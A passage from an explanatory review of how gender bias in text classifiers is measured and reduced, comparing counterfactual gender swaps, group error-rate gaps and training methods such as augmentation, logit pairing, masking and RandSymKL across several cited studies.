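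The models' explanations support the same conclusion. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but classed the same sentence with "trans people" as hatred of a group. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 sentence patterns in which Hy4 missed hatred of women. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and "women like you" may be more common in personal quarrels than "trans people like you". Even so, general sensitivity to wording would not explain why the extra errors are mainly in sentences about women.

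## Biases that matching predictions do not reveal

Wang and Song tested sentences that differed only in the word for the group. Real abuse of women also differs from that of men in what it says, and a classifier may be worse at recognising one than the other.

Suppose a classifier ignores gendered words completely, and catches 90% of comments with a plain insult such as "idiot" but only 40% of comments that demean someone's looks in ordinary words. These numbers are invented.

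| Kind of abuse | About women | Missed | About men | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insults | 500 | 50 | 900 | 90 |
| Demeaning remarks about looks | 500 | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 350 | 1,000 | 150 |

Swapping the gender in all 2,000 comments changes no labels, so the mismatch rate is zero. Yet the classifier misses 35% of the abuse of women and 15% of the abuse of men. It misses the same share of each kind of abuse for both genders. The gap arises because half of the abuse of women is of the kind it misses most often, compared with a tenth of the abuse of men.

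Language models have trouble with remarks of this kind. In *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025), a study of sexist and misogynistic comments on the programming site GitHub, GPT-4o missed 103 of 440 cases and raised only six false alarms. Remarks about physical appearance were the most common type of miss, with 22 cases. The study has no matching set of abusive comments about men, so it does not measure whether GPT-4o misses abuse of women more often than abuse of men.

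Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, edited portrait photographs to change signs of a person's sex, such as facial hair and the jawline, and checked if the edits changed a classifier's prediction of whether the person was blond. Training the classifier to treat both versions alike cut the mismatch rate from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the gap in error rates between women and men rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points.

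Jung and colleagues attribute this to features that tend to correlate with a person's sex but that the edit doesn't change, such as hair length. A classifier can rely on hair length without producing any mismatches. In comments, the choice of insult can be another such feature.

### Measuring the gap in errors

A group error gap compares a classifier's mistakes on texts about different groups. For each gender g:

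false-negative rate FNR(g) = abusive texts about g that the classifier misses / all abusive texts about g

false-positive rate FPR(g) = harmless texts about g that the classifier flags / all harmless texts about g

true-positive rate TPR(g) = 1 − FNR(g)

The true-positive rate difference is TPR(female) − TPR(male). In the invented example, it is 65% − 85%, or −20 percentage points. Some researchers report only its absolute value, which does not show whose abuse the classifier misses more often.

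Dixon and colleagues used two related measures in their work on identity terms. The false-negative equality difference adds up how far each group's rate is from the overall rate, and the false-positive equality difference does the same for false alarms:

FNED = Σ |FNR − FNR(g)|

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR(g)|

The overall false-negative rate in the example is 25%, so the FNED is 10 + 10 = 20 points. With only two groups, the overall rate lies between the two group rates, so the equality difference is the absolute gap between them. The sum tends to grow as more groups are added.

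A tester needs to measure both false negatives and false positives. A classifier that flags every comment about women has a perfect true-positive rate on abuse of women, but it also flags every harmless comment about them.

### Template sentences and real texts

In *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023) compared errors on female, male and gender-neutral sentences. They filled templates such as "You are a [adjective] [person]" with words of each kind, making 1,002 sentences per group, half of them abusive. The neutral words included "sibling", "spouse" and the rare "nibling" (a niece or nephew). They trained a classifier on each of three collections of tweets, after rewriting some of the tweets in gender-neutral language.

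Their main measures do not depend on a threshold. Each figure below is the chance that a random abusive sentence scores higher than a random harmless one, when one of the two is about the group in question and the other is about a different group. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. These results are for the collection with the largest differences.

| Group | Harmless sentence about the group, abusive one about others | Abusive sentence about the group, harmless one about others |
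|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Men | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Gender-neutral | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The classifier tended to score sentences about women too high. It often ranked harmless sentences about women above abusive sentences about other people, but seldom ranked abusive sentences about women too low. At one point the paper describes a downward shift in the scores for women, which does not fit these results. The pattern was weaker in a second collection, and the third showed almost no differences.

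Sobhani and colleagues suggest that the neutral results resemble the male ones because most neutral words are closer to male words in word embeddings. A simpler explanation is that 3,383 of the about 17,000 training tweets are labelled sexist, so the classifier probably learned to associate words for women, but not male or neutral words, with abuse.

The three groups share the same templates, so a classifier that ignores gendered words would have no error gap between the groups. Measuring error gaps on template sentences therefore misses the same biases as a gender swap. To find a gap like the one in the invented example, a tester needs texts that people actually wrote about women and men.

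In *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, Sobhani and Delany (2024) took their test texts from the datasets themselves. They used a program to sort the texts into those about women and those about men, based on grammatical patterns containing a gendered word, such as "that guy" or "her face". They then compared how often a BERT classifier correctly labelled the texts about each gender.

| Texts | Offensive texts, female minus male | Inoffensive texts, female minus male | Accuracy on real texts | Accuracy on templates |
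|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist, racist and neutral tweets | +9.3 points | −8.6 points | 82.7% | 68.6% |
| Hateful, offensive and other tweets | +2.0 points | −8.3 points | 93.0% | 73.0% |
| Posts from several websites | +3.3 points | −10.9 points | 80.8% | 78.5% |

All three classifiers caught offensive texts about women more often than those about men, but they also wrongly flagged harmless texts about women more often, by 8 to 11 points. The bias ran the opposite way in the invented example and in Hy4 Preview, which missed more hatred of women. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and its training data.

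On toxicity comments whose gender was already known, the program that identifies gender was right for 93.8% of those it marked as female but only 71.9% of those it marked as male. It also does not recognise names. Random errors in identifying gender would usually make a gap look smaller than it is.

A gap in real texts can come from the gendered words, other differences between the texts, or both. Wang and Song separated these causes for gaps in false alarms. The model GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. In sentences that were identical except for the group, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. Of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people, 8 were on slurs that members of the group use among themselves, and the test includes such slurs for only some groups.

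Wang and Song attribute such gaps to how the test was put together. This is fair when the test's designers chose the mix of sentences. On a website, the mix comes from the users, and people whose harmless posts keep getting removed are harmed just as much when the slur is the cause.

### Both measures on the same models

In *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues measured score shifts and error gaps for several versions of BERT and ALBERT. The models either predicted people's occupations from their biographies or detected toxic comments. The table shows three versions of BERT. The second was trained on texts with gender-swapped copies added, and the third used Sent-debias, a method that removes the part of the model's sentence representation that distinguishes male from female wording.

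| Version of BERT | Score shift, biographies | True-positive gap, biographies | Score shift, comments | True-positive gap, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.051 | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.044 |
| Swapped copies added | 0.008 | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.027 |
| Sent-debias | 0.007 | 0.132 | 0.069 | 0.074 |

On the biographies, Tokpo and colleagues found that the average score shift and the true-positive gap generally rose and fell together, but did not fall by similar amounts. Sent-debias removed 86% of the average score shift but hardly changed the true-positive gap.

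On the comments, Sent-debias reduced the shift but appeared to widen the gap. Each of the two gaps has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the widening may be due to chance, although ALBERT's gap also grew.

The false alarms on comments most resemble the invented example. When BERT's training data included gender-swapped copies, its average score shift was only 0.010, so gendered words had little influence on its scores. Its false-positive rates for comments about women and men still differed by 6.5 points, down from 11.8. Much of the remaining gap probably came from other differences between the comments. The researchers left out comments with toxicity ratings above 0 and up to 0.5, so these figures exclude many of the borderline remarks that a moderator would find hardest to judge.

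In September 2025, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues made the same comparison for newer models in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They calculated the average score shift, which they call individual unfairness, and the gaps in error rates. They fine-tuned BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa, and only prompted the other three models. These are the results for gender on Civil Comments, in percentage points except for accuracy.

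| Model | Accuracy | Average score shift | False-negative gap | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.1% | 0.66 | 11.98 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa | 88.3% | 0.60 | 2.78 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 74.6% | 2.94 | 1.03 | 3.52 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 79.8% | 2.41 | 3.71 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 69.2% | 3.40 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

The larger Qwen model's scores shifted the most under a gender swap, but its error rates for the two genders were almost equal. It was also the least accurate model. BERT's scores barely changed under a swap, yet its false-negative rates for the two genders differed by 12 points.

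Reducing the score shift did not reliably reduce the gaps either. The researchers trained eight versions of BERT and RoBERTa with swapped copies. The average shift for gender fell in all eight, but the false-negative gap grew in five.

Four of those five increases were on a smaller collection, with 800 test comments for each gender, and may be noise. If a tenth of the comments were toxic, each false-negative rate would be based on 80 comments. If the classifier missed half of those, the gap between two such rates would have a margin of error of about 15 points, while the largest of the four increases was 4.1 points.

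A general drawback of error gaps is that they compare different texts, which may differ in difficulty, and use only the abusive or only the harmless ones. A score shift compares two versions of the same text, so differences in difficulty between texts cancel out. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues found that error gaps measured on one sample predicted how models would rank on another no better than chance. The average score shift ranked the prompted models' variants in the same order on both samples.

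The study mainly examined explanations, which estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. The best methods were good at finding predictions that depended on identity words. For comments about race, the half of predictions that one method picked out shifted by an average of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the rest. But no explanation-based measure predicted the models' error gaps. This is unsurprising because the measures covered only identity words, and a classifier whose predictions don't depend on those words can still have a gap.

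### Who wrote the text

Changing "husband" to "wife" changes who a comment mentions but leaves the rest as its author wrote it. A classifier that misreads men's writing more often than women's would do so in both versions, so matching predictions would not reveal this bias. The gender of the writer is easy to confuse with the gender of the person mentioned. Sobhani and Delany at one point describe a difference between "male-written" and "female-written" tweets, although their program identifies the gender of the person a text mentions.

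Adding an author's name to a text, as Marcé and Poliak did with "Vanessa tweeted", changes only who appears to have written it. To study the writing itself, researchers need texts whose authors' gender is known.

In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) ran sentiment and emotion classifiers on 1,711,514 posts from TalkLife, a social network where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood. The posts came from 146,883 people who had given their gender as male or female. The researchers counted two kinds of error. In a valence error, the classifier labels a post positive when its author chose a negative mood, or the reverse. In a salience error, it labels an emotional post neutral.

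In all 18 combinations of a classifier with positive or negative posts, valence errors were significantly more common for men. Errors were also significantly more common for men in 43 of 45 combinations with broader emotions such as anger, and in 115 of 144 with individual moods. Women never had a significantly higher error rate. Nine language models showed the same pattern, but the researchers treat that result as exploratory because it was not part of their registered plan.

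Men might choose their mood tags less carefully, which would look like classifier error. A second dataset, with 1,001 descriptions of events each written to fit an assigned emotion, makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Readers guessing the emotion were wrong 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. People apparently find men's emotions harder to read too, and classifiers trained on human labels may inherit the problem.

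Smirnov and colleagues also calculated how far such errors could distort a comparison between two groups. If a classifier misses a share e of women's emotional posts and e + Δ of men's, then a group of women will appear to express the emotion more often than an equally emotional group of men, by

(1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

Miss rates of 20% and 28% produce a false difference of about 11%. The false difference exceeded 10% for 48% of the combinations of classifier and mood. Averaged over the classifiers, it was largest for "excited" (24%) and smallest for "annoyed" (4%).

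These results concern emotions, so they do not show whether toxicity classifiers flag more harmless posts by men or by women. Testing this would require a similar collection of posts with known authors and reliable toxicity labels.

### Which question each measure answers

| Measure | Question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch rate or score shift | Do the gendered words affect the label or score? | Swapped pairs that deserve the same label |
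| Error gap on template sentences | Do the gendered words cause more errors for one gender? | Matching sentences with correct labels |
| False-negative gap on real texts | Does the classifier miss more abuse of one gender? | Abusive texts with correct labels and a known target |
| False-positive gap on real texts | Does it flag more harmless texts about one gender? | Harmless texts with correct labels and a known subject |
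| Error gap by author | Does it make more mistakes on one gender's writing? | Texts with correct labels and known authors |

Gaps in error rates are only as reliable as the labels used to measure them. If raters label demeaning remarks about women's looks as harmless, a classifier that misses those remarks will appear correct.

The Bangla comments that Joy and colleagues swapped already have labels from their original collections. A tester could sort the original hate-speech comments by the gender of the person attacked and compare the classifier's false-negative rates for each group. Someone would have to check whom each comment attacks, because many mention both a man and a woman.

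## Training classifiers to give matching predictions

Some classifiers in the last section had smaller score shifts because their training data included gender-swapped copies of the texts. Adding these copies is the simplest of several methods for making a classifier treat both texts in a pair alike. The methods differ mainly in what goes into the loss, the number that training minimizes.

### Losses that use both versions

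For a text x with the correct label y, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

J(x, y) = −ln(probability that the classifier gives to y)

Suppose a harmless comment gets a toxicity score of 0.3 when it mentions a husband and 0.6 when it mentions a wife. The classifier then gives the correct label, "not toxic", a probability of 0.7 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so the cross-entropies are 0.357 and 0.916. If the training data contain only the version about the husband, the loss is 0.357 whatever score the other version gets.

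Training on both versions adds the second cross-entropy:

loss = J(x, y) + J(x′, y)

Park, Shin and Fung used gender-swapped copies in this way for abusive-language detection in 2018. In the example, the loss is now 1.273. Most of it comes from the version about the wife, so training lowers that version's score faster. No term in the loss compares the two scores, so they approach each other only because both texts have the same label. The copy gets its label from the original, so the method depends on label invariance, as the test does.

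Garg and colleagues compare the two versions directly. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, uses the logit g(x), which is the log-odds of "toxic":

g(x) = ln[f(x) / (1 − f(x))]

loss = J(x, y) + λ |g(x) − g(x′)|

The number λ sets how heavily the loss weights a difference between the versions relative to a wrong label. The logits in the example are −0.85 and 0.41, so with λ = 1 the loss is 0.357 + 1.253, or 1.61. Garg and colleagues save computation by comparing each training comment with one randomly chosen version of it at a time.

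A third kind of loss aligns the representations, the lists of numbers h(x) that a model computes from a text and that its last layer turns into a label. Joy and colleagues recommended this method in the 2024 version of their Bangla paper. A typical form is

loss = J(x, y) + λ[1 − cos(h(x), h(x′))]

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. Similar representations can still lead to different labels. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, which is a penalty of only 0.04. If the last layer subtracts the second number from the first, though, it gets −1 for one text and +1 for the other, which correspond to scores of 0.27 and 0.73.

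RandSymKL, the method in the 2026 version by Joy and colleagues, compares the output probabilities instead. Let P be the probabilities for the male version and Q those for the female version:

loss = J(xᵣ, y) + λ[KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)]

Here xᵣ is whichever of the two versions the training program picks at random at each step. KL is the measure of difference used in the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but with natural logarithms. The penalty adds KL in both directions, so it is the same whichever version comes first. For the comment about the husband and wife, the two KL terms are 0.184 and 0.192, which add up to 0.376. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.733 if the program picks the version about the husband and 1.292 if it picks the one about the wife.

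With two labels, the KL penalty equals the score shift multiplied by the difference in logits (0.3 × 1.253 in the example). RandSymKL is therefore similar to logit pairing, but it gives a smaller penalty to changes that hardly affect the score. If the scores are 0.98 and 0.995, the logits differ by 1.4, but the KL penalty is only 0.02.

The random choice is meant to keep the classifier from favoring one gender's version, which could happen if the cross-entropy always came from the male text. Over many steps the program picks each version about half the time, so on average the first term is the same as in training on both versions, but with half the weight.

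A classifier that gives every text the same score has zero penalty under both logit pairing and RandSymKL. Only the cross-entropy term discourages this, and a large λ reduces that term's influence.

### Masking the gendered words

Masking changes the text instead of the loss. A program replaces every gendered word on a list with the same marker, so "My husband never listens" and "My wife never listens" both become "My [person] never listens". A classifier gives identical texts identical scores, so if the mask covers every word and name that the swap changes, there can be no mismatches, whatever the classifier has learned. In the 2024 version of the Bangla study, masking produced zero mismatches on all four tasks. This confirms that the program masked the right words, but it is not evidence about the quality of the labels.

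In an example from Garg and colleagues, who call the method blindness, masking changed the toxicity scores of "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" from 0.98 and 0.02 to 0.61 for both. At a threshold of 0.5, masking removes the mismatch but increases the number of mistakes from one to two, because the classifier now labels both sentences toxic.

Masking also has no effect on words outside the list. "Christian" was not on the list used in training, and the masked classifier scored "Some people are Christian" at 0.16, below the 0.61 for the listed groups.

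In the 2026 version, the Bangla classifiers averaged 87.46% accuracy with masking and 91.10% after ordinary training on the same tasks. The dictionary probably explains part of the gap. Besides words such as "husband", it contains the Bangla for "liar", "murderer", "fool" and "pig", because these have masculine and feminine forms. Masking the whole dictionary therefore hides these insults from classifiers meant to detect insults. A shorter list would probably reduce accuracy less, but it would no longer guarantee zero mismatches on pairs made with the full dictionary.

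### Logit pairing and its replication

Garg and colleagues tested masking, augmentation and logit pairing on convolutional networks, an older type of classifier that looks for short patterns of words. They trained each version ten times on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and averaged the results. The methods used 35 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", and the researchers held back another 15 to see whether the effect carried over to them.

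Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues at Carleton College repeated the experiment in *Replication of “Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness”*. The original test comments were private, so they used Civil Comments instead. The table gives the average score shift on non-toxic comments.

| Method | Original, listed terms | Original, held-back terms | Replication, listed terms | Replication, held-back terms |
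|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.064 | 0.175 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.179 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.024 | 0.126 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.034 | 0.141 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.038 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.035 |

In Garg and colleagues' original experiment, logit pairing almost eliminated the shift for listed terms, while augmentation barely reduced it. In Zeng and colleagues' replication, augmentation did better than logit pairing with λ set to 1. One likely reason is the number of copies added. Zeng and colleagues added every possible substitution, which meant 34 copies for a comment with one listed term, and Garg and colleagues may have added fewer. When Zeng and colleagues added a single random copy per comment, the shift fell only from 0.064 to 0.056, about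 as small a reduction as in the original experiment.

In the original results, logit pairing generalised better to held-back terms than masking did, as Garg and colleagues say, but even with λ at 5 it removed only about a sixth of the shift. The shift fell much further in the replication, from 0.175 to 0.035, but Zeng and colleagues found that the classifier had achieved this by labelling most comments non-toxic. It scored five sentences of the form "Some people are gay", each naming a different group, between 0.060 and 0.065. These low scores are correct, but the classifier also missed far more toxic comments than the one with ordinary training.

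The original classifiers showed a milder form of the same trade-off. On ordinary test comments, all the methods ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about equally well. On comments that contained identity terms, the methods that reduced the score shift wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but also caught fewer toxic ones. In the replication, detection of toxic comments fell much more steeply as λ increased. A test on general comments can easily miss this drop in detection, because most such comments presumably don't mention a group.

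Logit pairing with λ at 5 also moved the group error gaps in opposite directions. It cut the average difference between groups in the share of harmless comments passed from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but raised the difference in the share of toxic comments caught from 8.2 to 11.2 points. Setting λ to 0.05 lowered both differences, to 5.8 and 7.8 points, and still halved the score shift. This looks like the best compromise among the settings tested, even though it leaves a much larger score shift than the others.

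Garg and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, so that it would not push the classifier to score asymmetric pairs such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" alike. This restriction made little difference. With λ at 1, the average shift on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029.

The reason is that logit pairing makes the networks represent identity terms more similarly. Each word has its own list of numbers, and under ordinary training the lists for two identity terms had an average cosine similarity of 0.25. Logit pairing on non-toxic comments, with λ at 5, raised it to 0.81. Once "gay" and "straight" have nearly the same representation, the classifier can hardly tell them apart in any comment, toxic or not. Leaving asymmetric pairs out of the penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier will still treat them differently, although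 Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried to choose the pairs more carefully with a likelihood filter.

### Testing only on earlier mismatches

In 2024, Joy and colleagues compared several of these methods with ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on labelled comments from the task without swapped copies or a penalty. They tested every method only on the pairs that the four original classifiers had labelled inconsistently.

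| Method | Sentiment | Sarcasm | Toxicity | Hate speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 218 | 45 | 528 | 525 | 1,316 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30 | 5 | 55 | 243 | 333 |
| Cosine alignment | 8 | 5 | 50 | 119 | 182 |
| Augmentation | 18 | 4 | 25 | 36 | 83 |
| Masking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning is not designed to reduce gender bias, yet it removed about 80% of the mismatches when averaged over the four tasks (or 75% of all mismatches combined, because the hate-speech task has more pairs). Some of that drop may be real. Fine-tuning usually makes a classifier more accurate and more certain, so fewer comments score close to the threshold.

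But some of the drop would have appeared even if fine-tuning had not reduced mismatches overall, because the researchers chose only test pairs on which the original classifier mismatched. A retrained classifier can only do as well or better on those pairs, and the count leaves out any new mismatches on other pairs.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 pairs, of which 1,000 are so borderline that any newly trained classifier has a 50% chance of a mismatch on each. The other 9,000 never produce a mismatch. The first classifier has about 500 mismatches. A second classifier, trained in the same way from a different random starting point, also has about 500, but only about 250 are on the same pairs. If a test used only the pairs that the first classifier mismatched, retraining would appear to halve the bias, although the two classifiers are equally inconsistent.

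More generally, if p is the chance that a newly trained classifier mismatches on a given pair, then

share of the selected pairs that mismatch again = (average of p²) / (average of p)

with both averages taken over all pairs. This is 1 only if every pair either always or never produces a mismatch.

After fine-tuning, the toxicity classifier still gave mismatched predictions on 55 of the 528 selected pairs, or 10.4%. The original classifier's mismatch rate over all 7,057 pairs was 7.5%. Another classifier with the same overall rate, but with mismatches almost unrelated to the original's, would mismatch on about as many of the selected pairs. The total number of mismatches would be unchanged if the fine-tuned classifier produced 473 new ones among the 6,529 pairs outside the test, a rate of 7.2%. That may well not have happened, but the published count doesn't rule it out.

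Selecting mismatched pairs also distorts accuracy. With two possible labels, the original classifier makes exactly one error in each mismatched pair, so its accuracy on these pairs is 50%, however accurate it is on other comments. Almost any reasonable retraining will improve on that.

Comparing the retrained classifiers with each other is fairer, since none of them was used to choose the pairs. Augmentation left 83 mismatches, a quarter of the 333 left by ordinary fine-tuning, so the swapped copies probably helped. The case for cosine alignment is weaker because it left as many mismatches for sarcasm as ordinary fine-tuning did and only five fewer for toxicity, although it roughly halved those for hate speech and reduced those for sentiment even more. Joy and colleagues still preferred it to augmentation because its overall accuracy was better.

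### The results for RandSymKL

The 2026 version appears to have dropped this way of choosing test pairs. On a set made up entirely of mismatches, the original models could classify at most half of the texts correctly, but their average accuracy in the 2026 version is 56.17%. Their average FairScore, which is 0 when all predictions match, is 22.06%. The original models' mismatch rate on the old test set would have been 100%.

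| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy gap | FairScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 56.17% | 3.39% | 22.06% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.10% | 2.50% | 5.97% |
| Masking | 87.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Augmentation | 90.46% | 0.32% | 3.16% |
| Cosine alignment | 90.58% | 1.10% | 3.31% |
| RandSymKL | 90.66% | 0.29% | 1.69% |

Ordinary fine-tuning again accounts for most of the improvement over the original models. Those models had an accuracy of 56%, not much better than guessing between two equally common labels, so RandSymKL is better compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On that comparison, RandSymKL reduced the FairScore by 72%, from 5.97% to 1.69%, and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Augmentation reduced the FairScore by 47% and lowered accuracy slightly more. These results are better than any in the 2024 version, and they do not depend on comparing a retrained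 model with the one used to select the test.

Joy and colleagues also tested two variants of the method to see which parts matter. Always taking the cross-entropy from the male version gave a FairScore of 2.31%. Averaging the logits of the two versions, instead of picking one at random, gave 2.30%. The full method's 0.61-point advantage over averaging is statistically significant (p = 0.012) but small compared with the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, most of which both variants also achieve.

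The training and test pairs still come from the same dictionary, and the replacement names from the same list of 60. In the original logit-pairing experiment, the average shift was 0.002 for terms used in training and 0.076 for held-out terms, so success on familiar words may be weak evidence of success on others. A stricter test of RandSymKL would keep some kinship terms and names out of training and swap only those in the test.

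A website can run a classifier trained with RandSymKL on comments as written, which is a clear advantage over masking. The website needs no word list or gender-swapped version of each comment.

### Training on edits that change the label

Gender-swapped copies keep the label of the original. Another common method edits a text just enough to reverse its label and adds the edited text, with the new label, to the training data. Such texts are called counterfactually augmented data, a name easily confused with the name for gender-swap augmentation. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested how training on such data affects the way classifiers label harmless comments that contain gendered words or other identity terms.

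They trained classifiers for sexism and hate speech either on original texts alone or on a mix of original and edited texts. Edited texts made up about half of the hate-speech mix and about a quarter of the sexism mix. They then tested the classifiers on tweets that contain gendered words or identity terms, and on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short cases written to expose weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers. For sexism, they used only the HateCheck cases about women. These are the results for BERT.

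| Task and test | Harmless texts flagged, originals only | Harmless texts flagged, with edits | Abusive texts missed, originals only | Abusive texts missed, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

BERT's false alarms rose in three of the four tests, and those of a simpler classifier based on word counts rose in all four. BERT's did not rise on the HateCheck cases for hate speech, where the edited texts helped it recognise friendly statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims".

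The classifiers also caught more abuse, and their overall performance improved in every test. Going by the percentages for the sexism tweets, BERT missed about 390 sexist tweets instead of 750, but wrongly flagged about 390 harmless ones instead of 170. Some of this may be because it became more likely to flag any tweet. Sexist texts made up 44% of the original training data and half of the mixture, which would raise scores a little. Comparing the classifiers at thresholds where they miss the same share of sexist tweets would show how much of the increase in false alarms remains.

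Sen and colleagues trace the false alarms mainly to edits of gendered or identity words. Suppose an editor changes "Women can't drive" to "Beginners can't drive" and labels the new sentence non-sexist. The two training examples differ only in their first word, so the classifier learns to associate "women" with sexism. A gender swap would instead produce "Men can't drive" with the label "sexist", which weakens that association. The study is therefore not evidence that gender-swapped copies raise false alarms. For hate speech, mixing identity-word edits with other edits, such as adding "not", lowered false alarms without reducing overall performance.

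If retraining raises false alarms equally for comments about men and comments about women, a mismatch count will not show it.
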